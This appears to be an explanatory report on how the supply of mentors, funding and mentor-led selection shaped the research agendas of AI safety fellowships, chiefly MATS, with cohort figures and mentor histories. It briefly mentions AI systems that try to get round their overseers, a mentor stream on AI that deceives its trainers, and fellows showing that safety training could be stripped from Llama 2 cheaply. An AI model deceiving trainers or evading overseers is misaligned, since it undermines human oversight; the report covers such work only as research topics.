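# How the supply of mentors shaped what AI safety fellows work on

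## How a mentored fellowship decides what its fellows work on

An AI safety fellowship is a two- or three-month research placement for newcomers to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Each fellow works on a project under a more senior researcher, the mentor. Fellows include undergraduates, doctoral students, software engineers and policy officials. Mentors work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and research non-profits, and usually supervise fellows alongside their ordinary jobs.

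The largest programme is MATS, which began in late 2021 and is based in Berkeley, California. Its name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and was originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow in the winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. The stipend is $1,600 a week, and MATS provides travel, housing, an office and weekday meals. Mentor and fellow meet for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks the project and helps when it gets stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and give a talk at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to continue for another six or twelve months.

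Other programmes use different formats. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows at a time to London for nine weeks, each with an external mentor. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026.

Philanthropists pay for most of MATS. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave out more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and individual donors have given smaller sums. AI companies contribute their employees' time as mentors, and some run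 their own programmes. OpenAI, for example, opened a fellowship for September 2026 to February 2027 with its own mentors and priority areas that include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents.

The mix of topics in a cohort can affect the whole field. In MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023-24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues compared the cohort's roughly 60 fellows with the approximately 500 technical researchers in AI safety as a whole. They noted that, at that ratio, choosing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field.

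### From funders to projects

Usually, funders set the budget, organisers choose mentors and decide how many fellows each can take, mentors choose fellows, and fellows then settle on projects with their mentors. In describing how it chose mentors for winter 2024-25, MATS called this a "chain of trust". Its staff are not experts in every branch of the field, so at each step they rely on someone who knows the next step better.

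Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of fellows MATS can support depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about each cohort's mentors. A mentor whom funders admire can therefore enlarge the cohort as well as take on fellows.

MATS chooses mentors first and lets them select fellows, because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. On its fundraising page, MATS contrasts this with selecting applicants itself and pairing them with mentors afterwards. Letting mentors choose strongly affects the mix of research agendas, because they select for their own subject. In winter 2023-24, David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a kind of mathematical model, while Neel Nanda asked his to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Someone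 who did well on Nanda's task would not obviously suit Dalrymple's stream, so organisers have little room to rebalance a cohort once the mentors are in place.

Applicants have a say in where they go, but they can only choose among the streams that exist. In MATS's current system, they rank the streams, the streams rank them, and a matching process produces a single offer. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of those who accepted an offer in summer 2026 got their first choice.

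By the time a fellow and mentor discuss a project, the agenda is mostly settled. The most common arrangement in winter 2023-24 was for mentors to shape their fellows' research, and some assigned topics outright. The autumn 2026 stream descriptions from MATS show a similar range. Mentors in a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while mentors in a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens offer a short list of projects. Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, as long as they agree that the project is useful and viable. The main exception is the Anthropic stream, which spans several agendas. Its researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. A few fellows in earlier cohorts also switched mentors partway through when their interests diverged.

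### The main research agendas

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient reference for the technical agendas. It draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

- **Interpretability** explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that seeks the specific mechanisms, for example how a model represents deception internally and what happens when researchers alter that representation.
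- **Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, using standard tests, audits and deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous abilities.
- **Scalable oversight** looks for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, for instance by having two strong systems debate each other.
- **Control** develops ways to monitor a working system and intervene when necessary, including when the system may be trying to get round its overseers.
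- **Governance** studies the laws, standards and institutions that could reduce the risks. Bengio and colleagues leave policy research out of their scope.
- **Agency** is MATS's label for work, much of it theoretical, on how ideal agents behave, how they interact and how one agent's aims could be made to fit another's.

These areas overlap. Bengio and colleagues place the monitoring of untrusted, more capable systems under scalable oversight, though many researchers would call it control, and MATS combined oversight and control in one track in winter 2024-25. Interpretability overlaps with evaluations, since some AI companies now use interpretability techniques to supplement their alignment tests. MATS has also changed its tracks over time. The seven for autumn 2026 are Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building.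 Interpretability is not one of them, so anyone who wants to know its share of a recent cohort has to classify the streams one at a time.

### What sets the size of a stream

A stream's size is the smallest of three numbers: the mentor's cap, the places the organiser grants, and the suitable applicants who accept.

*stream size = min (mentor's cap, places granted, suitable applicants who accept)*

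The cap mostly depends on how much time the mentor has. In winter 2023-24, 95% of the mentors MATS surveyed said one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

The number of places each mentor gets depends on the organiser's budget and judgement. Rocket and colleagues describe allocating places by the value of the marginal fellow, the next one a mentor would take on, up to the mentor's cap. An experienced mentor might therefore get four places before a less experienced one gets any, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

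A specialised stream can run short of suitable applicants even when the programme as a whole turns away thousands, because a mentor needs applicants who suit that particular stream. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, but streams ranked only 189 of them as people they might take, for a cohort of about 120.

The rule is approximate, and caps are not always firm. Two mentors in winter 2023-24 ended up with more fellows than the cap they had given. For winter 2024-25, MATS asked prospective mentors how many fellows they expected to accept on average, rather than their maximum. Some mentors in that cohort also took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so either their real caps or the number of applicants they thought suitable was lower than the number of places granted.

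### From streams to an agenda's share

Stream sizes add up to the agenda mix in a simple way. The number of fellows in an agenda is the number of its mentors times their average stream size. The number in the whole cohort is the number of all mentors times the overall average. Dividing one by the other gives:

*share of fellows = share of mentors × (agenda's average stream size ÷ overall average stream size)*

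This is arithmetic and holds for any cohort, as long as co-mentors are counted the same way throughout. If a team of two counts as one stream in the averages, it must also count as one in the share of mentors.

An agenda can therefore gain fellows by attracting more mentors or by having each mentor take more fellows. Organisers who look only at the list of mentors will miss the effect of group size. In winter 2024-25, for example, interpretability had 18% of MATS's mentors but 23% of its fellows, while governance had 16% of mentors and 10% of fellows.

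### Three kinds of allocation

Economists say a limit "binds" when it determines the outcome. Here the smallest of the three numbers binds, so there are three kinds of allocation, one for each number that could be the smallest.

Allocation is supply-driven when mentors will not take more fellows, even though the organiser would grant more places and suitable applicants would fill them. The mix of research agendas then depends on who volunteers to mentor and how many fellows each mentor wants.

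A fellowship is priority-driven when the places granted to mentors limit how many fellows they take, and the organiser has set those limits by judging which agendas matter most. In the extreme case, the organiser turns a mentor away, granting zero places. The definition requires this judgement because a shortage of money can also limit places. If an organiser gives every mentor half the places they ask for, all the streams shrink but the mix of agendas stays as the mentors proposed it.

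Allocation is applicant-driven when fewer suitable applicants accept than mentors have time for and the organiser can fund. For example, a mentor may have time for four fellows and the organiser may have money for four, but only two suitable applicants accept.

In the same cohort, one stream may be at its mentor's cap while another is short of applicants, so the labels describe what limits most streams, or the streams large enough to move the total. One way to find what limits a particular stream is to ask what would have happened if one of the numbers had been higher by one. If another place would have gone unused because the mentor could take no more fellows, more money would not have changed that stream.

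### An invented cohort

Suppose a programme has ten mentors. Three work on interpretability and take 8, 3 and 3 fellows. The other seven take 2 each. There are enough suitable applicants to fill every place, and the organiser grants every mentor the number they ask for, so only the mentors' own limits determine how many fellows each one takes.

Interpretability has 30% of the mentors but 14 of the 28 fellows, or 50%. The formula gives the same result. The average interpretability stream has 4.67 fellows, against 2.8 across the programme, and multiplying 30% by that ratio of 1.67 gives 50%. Nobody in this programme decided that half of the fellows should work on interpretability. Most of the gap between its share of mentors and its share of fellows comes from one mentor, who supervises 8 fellows. Without that mentor's stream, interpretability would have 6 of 20 fellows, or 30%.

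Suppose the organiser thinks 50% is too much and sets a limit of four fellows per stream. Only the largest stream shrinks, so interpretability falls to 10 of 24 fellows, or 42%, and the programme loses four places. It can recover them only if other mentors take more fellows or new mentors join, and in this example the other seven mentors are already at their caps. If four of them agreed to take a third fellow, the cohort would return to 28 and interpretability would fall to 36%.

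| Case | Interpretability fellows | Other fellows | Total | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mentor takes their cap | 14 | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Limit of four per stream | 10 | 14 | 24 | 42% |
| Limit of four, and four other mentors take one more each | 10 | 18 | 28 | 36% |
| Limit of two per stream | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |
| No limit, but the largest stream finds only five suitable applicants | 11 | 14 | 25 | 44% |

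A limit of two makes all the streams equal, so interpretability's share of fellows matches its share of mentors, but the programme loses eight places. Whether any such limit is worthwhile depends on how good the lost places were. The mentor with eight fellows may be an unusually good supervisor, and the four people turned away may have no comparable offer elsewhere. But if the eighth fellow gets little of the mentor's time, or an eighth interpretability project adds little to the other seven, the loss is smaller than it looks in the table.

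### Why counts of mentors, fellows and talks disagree

In the invented cohort, interpretability accounts for 30% of mentors and 50% of fellows. Counting final talks would give a different share. If the interpretability fellows present in pairs and everyone else presents alone, interpretability has 7 of 21 talks, or 33%. If three of the other talks also use interpretability methods and are counted as interpretability, it has 10 of 21, or 48%.

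Published figures differ for similar reasons. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the winter 2023-24 talks featured interpretability, and that 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, the narrower category. They count 20 mentors at the start of the retrospective and 23 later in it. For winter 2024-25, MATS sorted fellows by their mentor's track, so a fellow who used interpretability methods under an evaluations mentor would be placed in evaluations, while a count of talks by subject could place the same fellow in interpretability.

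Pooled streams make counting even harder. In summer 2026, MATS had a "megastream" in which many mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere shared one application. It can be counted as one very large stream or many small ones, and the choice greatly changes the average stream size. Its fellows also had no single agenda on arrival, because they received their projects only in the second week.

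## 2021 to summer 2023: programmes that accepted almost every willing mentor

MATS began in late 2021, when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The aim was to get more people working on alignment theory, the mostly conceptual study of how to make an AI system's aims match what people intend. For the final exercise, each participant explained and extended an earlier piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. Participants signed up for the posts that interested them from those Hubinger had picked.

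The first full-scale cohort followed in summer 2022. In its call for applicants, SERI (2022) named six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The cohort ended up with seven mentors and 31 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The mentors' employers included OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, EleutherAI and Aligned AI.

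That autumn SERI MATS (2022) announced 17 mentors for the winter, with a separate stream for each research agenda. The new mentors included Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks and Victoria Krakovna. The winter cohort had 58 fellows, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*, and the summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. The average number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 in the first full cohort to 3.4 that winter, then rose to 4.0 in the summer. MATS nearly doubled in size between its first two full cohorts because it had more than twice as many mentors, and it barely grew in the next cohort, when it had two fewer mentors.

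By 2023 these mentors covered a wide range of work. That April, Ryan Kidd listed some of the work MATS supported, and who led it, in a comment under *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*.

| Line of work | People Kidd named |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities and traits | Owain Evans, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo, Dan Hendrycks |
| AI systems that could help with alignment research without acting as agents | Evan Hubinger, Janus (a pseudonym), Nicholas Kees Dupuis |
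| Interpretability and model editing | Neel Nanda, researchers at the company Conjecture, Alex Turner, Collin Burns |
| Theory meant to hold for many kinds of AI system | Vivek Hebbar, John Wentworth, Alex Turner, Quintin Pope |
| Governance and strategy | Jesse Clifton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Dan Hendrycks |

Four mentors are listed under two agendas, so one stream could add fellows to both. Two of the three mentors listed under governance also worked on evaluations, and MATS later had to seek out governance mentors.

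### The belief that mentor time was the limit

The organisers believed from early on that mentors' time limited what the programme could achieve. In 2022, SERI said it selected applicants strictly for this reason, and that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one who used up a mentor's hours.

The same belief led SERI to call MATS "mentor-centered". It promised mentors a lot of flexibility in how the programme ran and let them leave whenever they liked. It also preferred fellows to spend their first months on the mentor's established agenda, where they could be useful as research assistants. These terms made mentoring more attractive to busy researchers, and they meant that mentors decided most of what fellows studied.

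Figures from summer 2023 partly support the belief. In MATS's retrospective on that cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 461 people applied, 69 entered the online training phase and 60 went on to the research phase, 50 in person and ten remotely. Most of the nine who left came from two streams whose mentors made a second selection after training, a method Nanda also used. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a project. When MATS asked fellows whether their mentor would give them more time on request, 55% answered "probably not" or "definitely not".

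But mentor time did not limit every stream. One mentor took nobody because no application met their standards. MATS was also short of money that summer, which limited the total number of fellows. Rocket and colleagues describe mentor time as the main bottleneck and funding as a constraint. Both can be true, since some mentors may have been full while others had room for a fellow whom MATS could not afford. The retrospective does not break down caps and places by mentor, so it is hard to know how many streams were limited by time and how many by money.

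### How MATS chose mentors for summer 2023

Would-be mentors filled in an expression of interest, which MATS's executive team reviewed. According to Rocket and colleagues, the team chiefly considered five questions:

1. How much would this research agenda reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, at the margin?
2. How much "exploration value" does the agenda have? An unproven line of work might be worth supporting because it could help the field to a new way of thinking.
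3. How much experience does this person have in research and mentoring?
4. What would they do without MATS's support?
5. How would supporting them and their fellows shape the ideas and talent in the wider field?

Answering the first, second and fifth questions requires judging agendas or the field as a whole, so on paper MATS could put research priorities ahead of the supply of mentors. The organisers also described their aim in terms of what research to support. In 2022 SERI wanted to support many agendas so that they would not all fail for the same reason. By 2023 Rocket and colleagues were describing a "portfolio approach", with a range of research that might succeed overall even if some of the agendas proved unworkable.

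MATS had hardly any prospective mentors to turn down, so its selection criteria had little effect. In the comments under the retrospective, the organisers wrote that only about two people had offered to mentor and not received support, despite a broad call.

A rough calculation shows that those two decisions could not have mattered much. If MATS had accepted both people and given each four fellows, the cohort's average, they would have supervised 8 of the 60 fellows. Even if both had worked on the same neglected agenda, its share of fellows could have risen by only about 13 percentage points, and other mentors would have had to give up eight places.

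Mentors' own decisions also caused most of the change in the mentor list between cohorts. Ten of the 15 summer mentors had mentored the previous winter: Turner, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Wentworth, Lee Sharkey, Clifton, Nanda, Evans, Krakovna and Hebbar. The five newcomers were Perez, Janus, Dupuis, Jeffrey Ladish and Claudia Shi. Eight of the 17 people announced for the winter did not mentor that summer. MATS turned away only about two people in all, so at least six of the eight presumably did not offer to return.

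The mentor list changed after applications opened. The April call (SERI MATS, 2023) included Kokotajlo, who was not among the final 15, and did not yet include Shi.

MATS had one other way to influence the mix. Because money was short, it granted places by the value of the marginal fellow, and it could have used this rule to favour some agendas. But the examples that Rocket and colleagues give are about mentors' experience. The rule could also only hold streams below their caps, so if the team wanted more fellows in an agenda whose mentors were already full, it had to find another mentor.

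The count of two covers only people who came forward, and the organisers conceded that their outreach might have room for improvement. Some researchers working on a neglected agenda may never have heard of the call, or may have assumed that MATS was not for them.

### Who chose the project

Fellows had more say within a stream than the selection of mentors suggests. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed fellows on who set their research direction, about a quarter reported "total creative control". Another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned, and the remaining half were somewhere in between.

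MATS's stated policy had also changed to give fellows more say in their initial research direction. For winter 2022-23, SERI MATS told applicants that mentors would choose the initial direction and fellows would develop their own as the programme went on. For summer 2023, it said that fellow and mentor would typically choose the direction together. Some fellows also worked with people from other streams.

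We can't tell from the survey how many fellows left their mentor's agenda. Even fellows who reported full control had applied to a particular mentor, passed that mentor's test and often spent the training phase on that mentor's reading list. A fellow in Nanda's stream, for example, could choose freely among problems in mechanistic interpretability and report full control. One commenter on the open letter had the impression that fellows very often took their projects from Nanda's published list of open problems, partly to build their skills.

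In winter 2022-23, applicants with their own agenda could submit a research proposal to SERI MATS without naming a mentor. SERI MATS warned them that this would probably be harder than applying to a mentor's existing stream.

### What the summer 2023 fellows worked on

About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, such as showing that a model has a dangerous ability. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. MATS's *Summer 2023* mentions agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents), activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal signals) and cooperative AI among the rest. These shares are based on the closing talks, which did not cover every fellow's work, and some projects counted under several headings.

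These shares of projects were close to the two agendas' shares of mentors. Four of the 15 mentors, Evans, Perez, Hubinger and Hendrycks, were on Kidd's list for evaluations. Adding Ladish, whose fellows showed how cheaply someone could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models, makes five, or a third. Nanda and Sharkey worked on mechanistic interpretability, which is 13% of mentors, or 20% if Turner's work on interpretability and model editing counts. The comparison is crude because several of these mentors had other interests.

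So interpretability did not dominate a cohort for which MATS had accepted almost everyone who offered to mentor. Mentor supply can explain interpretability's later rise only if the list of mentors changed or interpretability mentors each took on more fellows.

The cohort's work had also moved away from MATS's original purpose. SERI had set out in 2021 to produce alignment theorists, and the programme's name included the word "theory". Less than two years later, roughly half of the projects were evaluations, demonstrations or mechanistic interpretability, which mostly involve experiments on real models. The simplest explanation is that a growing number of mentors did empirical work, although Kidd also defended the shift on its merits.

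### The open letter and the risk of deference

The April 2023 open letter argued that MATS was teaching people to do research without teaching them to judge which research was worth doing. Because alignment had no settled paradigm, the letter said, independent researchers needed an unusually good grasp of the philosophy of science. University students pick this up from advisers over several years, and how well they learn it depends on the adviser. MATS fellows had only a few months, so the letter called for many more seminars on scientific method and research strategy.

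The letter's author also doubted that "manual" mechanistic interpretability, in which people work out a network's mechanisms by hand, still made strategic sense, and favoured automated methods and methods that treat the model as a black box. A commenter named Hoagy, who worked from MATS's office, had just tried the automated approach by asking ChatGPT to explain individual neurons, and had found meaningful correlations for only one or two in 50. He concluded that automation first needed better theory, which manual work should help to supply without being the largest part of the effort. The letter's author then accepted that manual work had some value when researchers used it to test a specific theory.

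Another commenter thought that the letter had gone to the wrong people, because the organisers probably deferred to mentors on such matters. Kidd largely confirmed this, saying that MATS offered an optional general curriculum but mentors had the final say on which projects to offer and how to supervise them. A critic who persuaded Kidd that manual interpretability was a poor use of fellows' time would still have had to persuade the mentors, unless MATS was prepared to stop supporting them.

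Kidd and the author disagreed about how many agendas the field should pursue. The author thought it should develop perhaps five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, because resources and time were limited. Kidd preferred a diverse set that might prove useful in different circumstances. He saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms, beyond today's ways of training and overseeing models. That possibility is a reason to worry about a field that grows mainly by apprenticeship, because fellows who learn only their mentors' paradigms are unlikely to find new ones.

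In May 2023, in a post about criticisms of programmes that enlarge the field quickly, MATS addressed the worry that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to question important assumptions. It accepted that the concern was real and described several safeguards. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor saw the problem without adopting the view on trust. It invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another, and tried to house fellows with people from other streams. Each fellow also had to submit a research plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how the project would reduce it.

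The plans are the only one of these safeguards with published results, and the results are mixed. According to Rocket and colleagues, the average grade in summer 2023 was 74 out of 100. Fellows tended to lose most points on explaining the threat and how their project would help, and did better on the practical research plan. They rated their improvement in explaining how their research would do good at 5.9 out of 10, compared with about 7 for revising a research direction independently. Some mentors encouraged their fellows to prioritise their research over the plan. None of this measures deference directly, but it suggests that many fellows were better at carrying out a project than at explaining why it mattered.

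### Did the mix favour legible work?

When MATS published the summer 2023 figures, a commenter objected to the large shares of projects on evaluations and demonstrations (a third) and mechanistic interpretability (a fifth). The commenter saw signs that MATS was favouring legible work, meaning projects with quick feedback and results that outsiders can easily judge, over more speculative and more neglected agendas. Asked what the shares should have been, the commenter tentatively suggested half those shares or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations.

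Kidd replied that MATS was, for the moment, mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which tries to make AI systems built with roughly current methods safe, so most of its research should be of that kind. He thought that projects which often "touch reality" tended to have the best chance of reducing catastrophic risk, but that speculative agendas deserved support as a hedge and for their exploration value. He said the summer cohort had included agent foundations, cooperative AI, activation engineering and "cyborgism", which explores ways for people to work closely with language models. He added that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors.

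The cohort's papers give the critic some support. Of the 18 listed in MATS's *Summer 2023*, 17 have one of six mentors as a co-author: Nanda has five, Evans four, Hendrycks three, Perez and Ladish two each, and Sharkey one. None of the 18 is about agent foundations or cyborgism. Fellows in those areas may have published forum posts instead, so the list is weak evidence about how much good work they did. But a funder or applicant who judged MATS by its papers would mostly see evaluations and interpretability, and might reward the programme for producing more work in those areas.

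The critic's preferred mix would have been hard to reach that summer. If each of the 60 fellows had one project and no project counted twice, 20 fellows worked on evaluations and demonstrations, 12 on mechanistic interpretability and 28 on everything else. Halving the first two groups would have freed 16 places, and mentors in the other agendas would have had to take 44 fellows instead of 28, an increase of 57%. Only about two more people had offered to help. If nobody had taken the extra fellows, the cohort would have shrunk to 44, and evaluations and demonstrations would still have made up 23% of it.

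The organisers' two answers to this criticism are in some tension. Kidd defended the mix as about right, but the point about the two rejected mentors implies that MATS had little opportunity to choose it. Both answers hold only if the researchers who volunteered happened to offer roughly what the organisers wanted. That seems to have been the case in summer 2023, so the organisers did not have to decide how to handle a mismatch.

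## 2022 to 2024: interpretability mentors who took large groups

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had mentored at MATS since winter 2022-23. In winter 2023-24, he supervised ten of its 63 fellows, enough to shift the cohort's overall mix of research agendas. The other 53 fellows had 19 or 22 mentors, depending on which of MATS's counts is used, an average of between two and three fellows per mentor.

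### How Nanda chose and trained his fellows

Nanda admitted people in stages, which let him watch them do research before he agreed to supervise them. Rocket and colleagues describe how this worked in winter 2023-24:

1. Applicants did his ten-hour research task, on which they could spend at most 16 hours, and sent him what they had found.
2. He accepted 30 people for remote training, which ran from 20 November to 22 December.
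3. For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures, discussed papers and practised programming in pairs. One discussion asked whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.
4. For the last two weeks, they worked in pairs on a "research sprint", a short project of their own.
5. Nanda chose ten of them, mainly on the strength of the sprint. The successful pairs continued the same projects in the ten-week research phase, which began in January.

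The sprint let Nanda test how two people worked together over two weeks, and each pair began the research phase with a project under way.

Another 14 people audited the training, knowing that they could not continue to the research phase. Auditors were free to do the sprint, but as far as MATS knew, none did. MATS was short of money, so 24 participants received a stipend of $4,800 each and 15 took part unpaid. Paying those 15 at the same rate would have cost $72,000. The stipend figures cover only 39 people, although the 30 trainees and 14 auditors total 44.

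Two-thirds of the trainees spent five weeks training without getting a place with Nanda. Some still thought it worthwhile. Jay Bailey, whom Nanda turned down after the winter 2022-23 training, told MATS that it had helped settle whether mechanistic interpretability was the right long-term career. Nanda reported in 2025 that the median participant rated the remote phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. He also warned applicants that some people found the competition very stressful.

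Nanda kept the same structure in later years. For the winter 2026 cohort, he planned a slightly longer application task and a slightly smaller final group.

| | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2026, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Application task | About 10 hours, at most 16 | About 12 hours, at most 20 |
| Remote trainees | 30 | About 32 |
| Remote phase | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Fellows who continue | 10 | About 8 |
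| Research phase | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Nanda's time or the number of places MATS gave him probably limited his stream, rather than a shortage of suitable applicants. In summer 2025, five trainees who did not continue with him found other mentors in the same cohort, so at least some of the people he turned away were good enough for MATS.

Nanda's training also supplied other interpretability mentors with candidates. Arthur Conmy, a former colleague of Nanda's who now works at Anthropic, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda does not take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Mentors in other agendas who wanted more fellows had no comparable pool of people with five weeks' training in their subject. MATS's 2026 *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* includes an audit of 23 of Nanda's trainees who went through MATS's regular admissions.

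### How many people he has mentored

By August 2025, Nanda counted 50 junior researchers he had mentored in the previous three years, and more than 30 MATS papers he had supervised. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him that September, also put the number of researchers at about 50, but over four years. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the current description of his stream, puts it at about 60.

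MATS ran six cohorts from winter 2022-23 to summer 2025. If Nanda mentored in all of them, 50 people is an average of about eight per cohort, which fits the ten he took in winter 2023-24 and the eight he took in summer 2025. If they all worked in pairs, 30 papers is slightly more than one per pair. Some of the extra papers probably came from fellows who stayed on after the main programme and wrote a second one. Others may have come from trainees who never joined his stream, since in summer 2025 he helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers.

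By autumn 2026, MATS had trained more than 527 people. Nanda had therefore mentored roughly one in nine of them, although the programme has had dozens of mentors.

### What a large stream costs the mentor

Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how many hours a week their mentor spent communicating with them. The median was 2.0 and the mean was 3.0. At those rates, a mentor with three fellows would spend six to nine hours a week on them. A mentor with ten would spend 20 to 30 hours, or half to three-quarters of a full-time job, which is hardly possible for someone who also leads a research team.

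Those totals are too high for a mentor who sees fellows together, because two people in the same one-hour meeting each report an hour. For winter 2026, Nanda planned to meet each pair for an hour and a half a week. If he did the same in winter 2023-24, he spent 7.5 hours a week meeting his five pairs, or 75 hours over the research phase. A mentor who met three fellows separately for two and a half hours each a week would spend about the same time. The 75 hours exclude messages, comments on drafts, the five weeks of training and judging applications, so his real total must have been much higher.

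A comparison with Alex Turner, another interpretability mentor, suggests that pairing fellows is not what makes a large stream feasible. Turner meets each fellow alone for about 45 minutes a week, according to Turner and Cloud, who now run a stream together. Nanda's hour and a half per pair also works out at 45 minutes of his time per fellow. Pairing gives each fellow twice as long with the mentor, though they have to share it, and takes no more of the mentor's time. Four fellows under Turner's arrangement need three hours of these meetings a week and ten under Nanda's need 7.5, so Nanda's stream was larger mostly because he gave more hours.

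Both figures are well below the two or three hours that fellows reported on average, and Nanda's approach helps explain how he kept his low. He expects fellows to work independently and sees his main job as helping them judge which problem to choose, how to design an experiment and when to abandon an idea. This help takes little time to give, although the judgement behind it takes years to acquire. Other mentors also left the details to fellows. In summer 2023, about half of the fellows MATS surveyed said that their mentor discussed only the high-level side of their project.

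MATS's research managers, introduced in winter 2023-24, also saved mentors some time. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher whose fellows had tried the arrangement the previous autumn, said the managers' notes gave him almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins. Other mentors reported smaller savings. The median mentor gained four productive hours over the ten weeks, less than Nanda would spend on three meetings with one pair.

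Almost all mentors (95%) said that one more fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from the fellows they already had. The 95% figure doesn't show how much time they would lose, since a mentor who expected to lose one hour a week counts the same as one who expected to lose five. The lost time didn't deter most mentors, who had asked for more fellows than MATS could give them.

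They may have expected the fellows' work to be worth the time. But many fewer mentors than expected found that the programme had advanced their own agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for too much from ten weeks. A mentor who already has a training course, a list of open problems and a few earlier fellows to help probably gets more research out of each hour of mentoring. If so, the mentors with the largest streams also have the strongest reasons to keep them large.

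*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* counts 36 fellows who stayed on after the main programme, from April to July 2024. Their mentors continued to supervise them, though less often. A mentor who takes a group in every cohort may therefore supervise old and new fellows at the same time. Conmy tries to pair new fellows with ones who have stayed on.

### Fellows who became mentors

Large streams can also produce more mentors. If one fellow in ten went on to mentor, whatever their agenda, a stream of ten would produce an average of one new mentor per cohort, and a stream of two would produce one every five cohorts. The real rate is unknown, but several careers show how fellows become mentors.

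Conmy's case is the clearest in Nanda's stream. His publications list includes a paper about a single component of a language model, which he worked on with Nanda in summer 2023. Cody Rushing, a co-author, wrote in *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023* that he had done the work as part of that summer's cohort, and credited Conmy with much of it. That July a funder gave Conmy $52,000 to spend six months working with Nanda.

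In the grant record, *Arthur Conmy*, the funder praises Conmy's earlier research and also cites Nanda's success as a mentor. The example given is Wes Gurnee, a fellow in Nanda's first MATS stream, who had written what the funder considered an excellent paper. So a good result from one of Nanda's fellows helped another person get funding to work with him, without anyone having to decide that interpretability should grow.

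By the next cohort, Conmy was helping newer fellows. MATS's *Winter 2024*, a page on the winter 2023-24 cohort, lists a paper by three fellows, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and Joseph Bloom, with Conmy and Nanda as the last two authors. Conmy joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and later opened his own MATS stream. According to an earlier version of MATS's page *Arthur Conmy*, from his time at Google DeepMind, he led two more research projects through MATS, one on interpreting models that reason step by step and one on drawing out knowledge that a model has been trained to hide.

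Alex Cloud became a mentor even faster. He was one of Turner's four fellows in summer 2024 and the lead author of their paper on training a network so that particular abilities end up in known parts of it. Turner made him a co-mentor at the start of the next cohort, in winter 2024-25. Alex Infanger, a fellow that winter, worked closely with Cloud and said Cloud had taught him how to design, run and write up experiments. Turner's stream had gained a second supervisor within about half a year, without needing to recruit anyone from outside.

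Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in winter 2022-23 and a mentor a year later. As a fellow, he was mentored by Evan Hubinger, whose stream was about AI systems that deceive the people training them. According to MATS, Hoogland became interested during the programme in how AI systems develop as they train. This led him to help start developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. He now directs Timaeus, an organisation that works on it.

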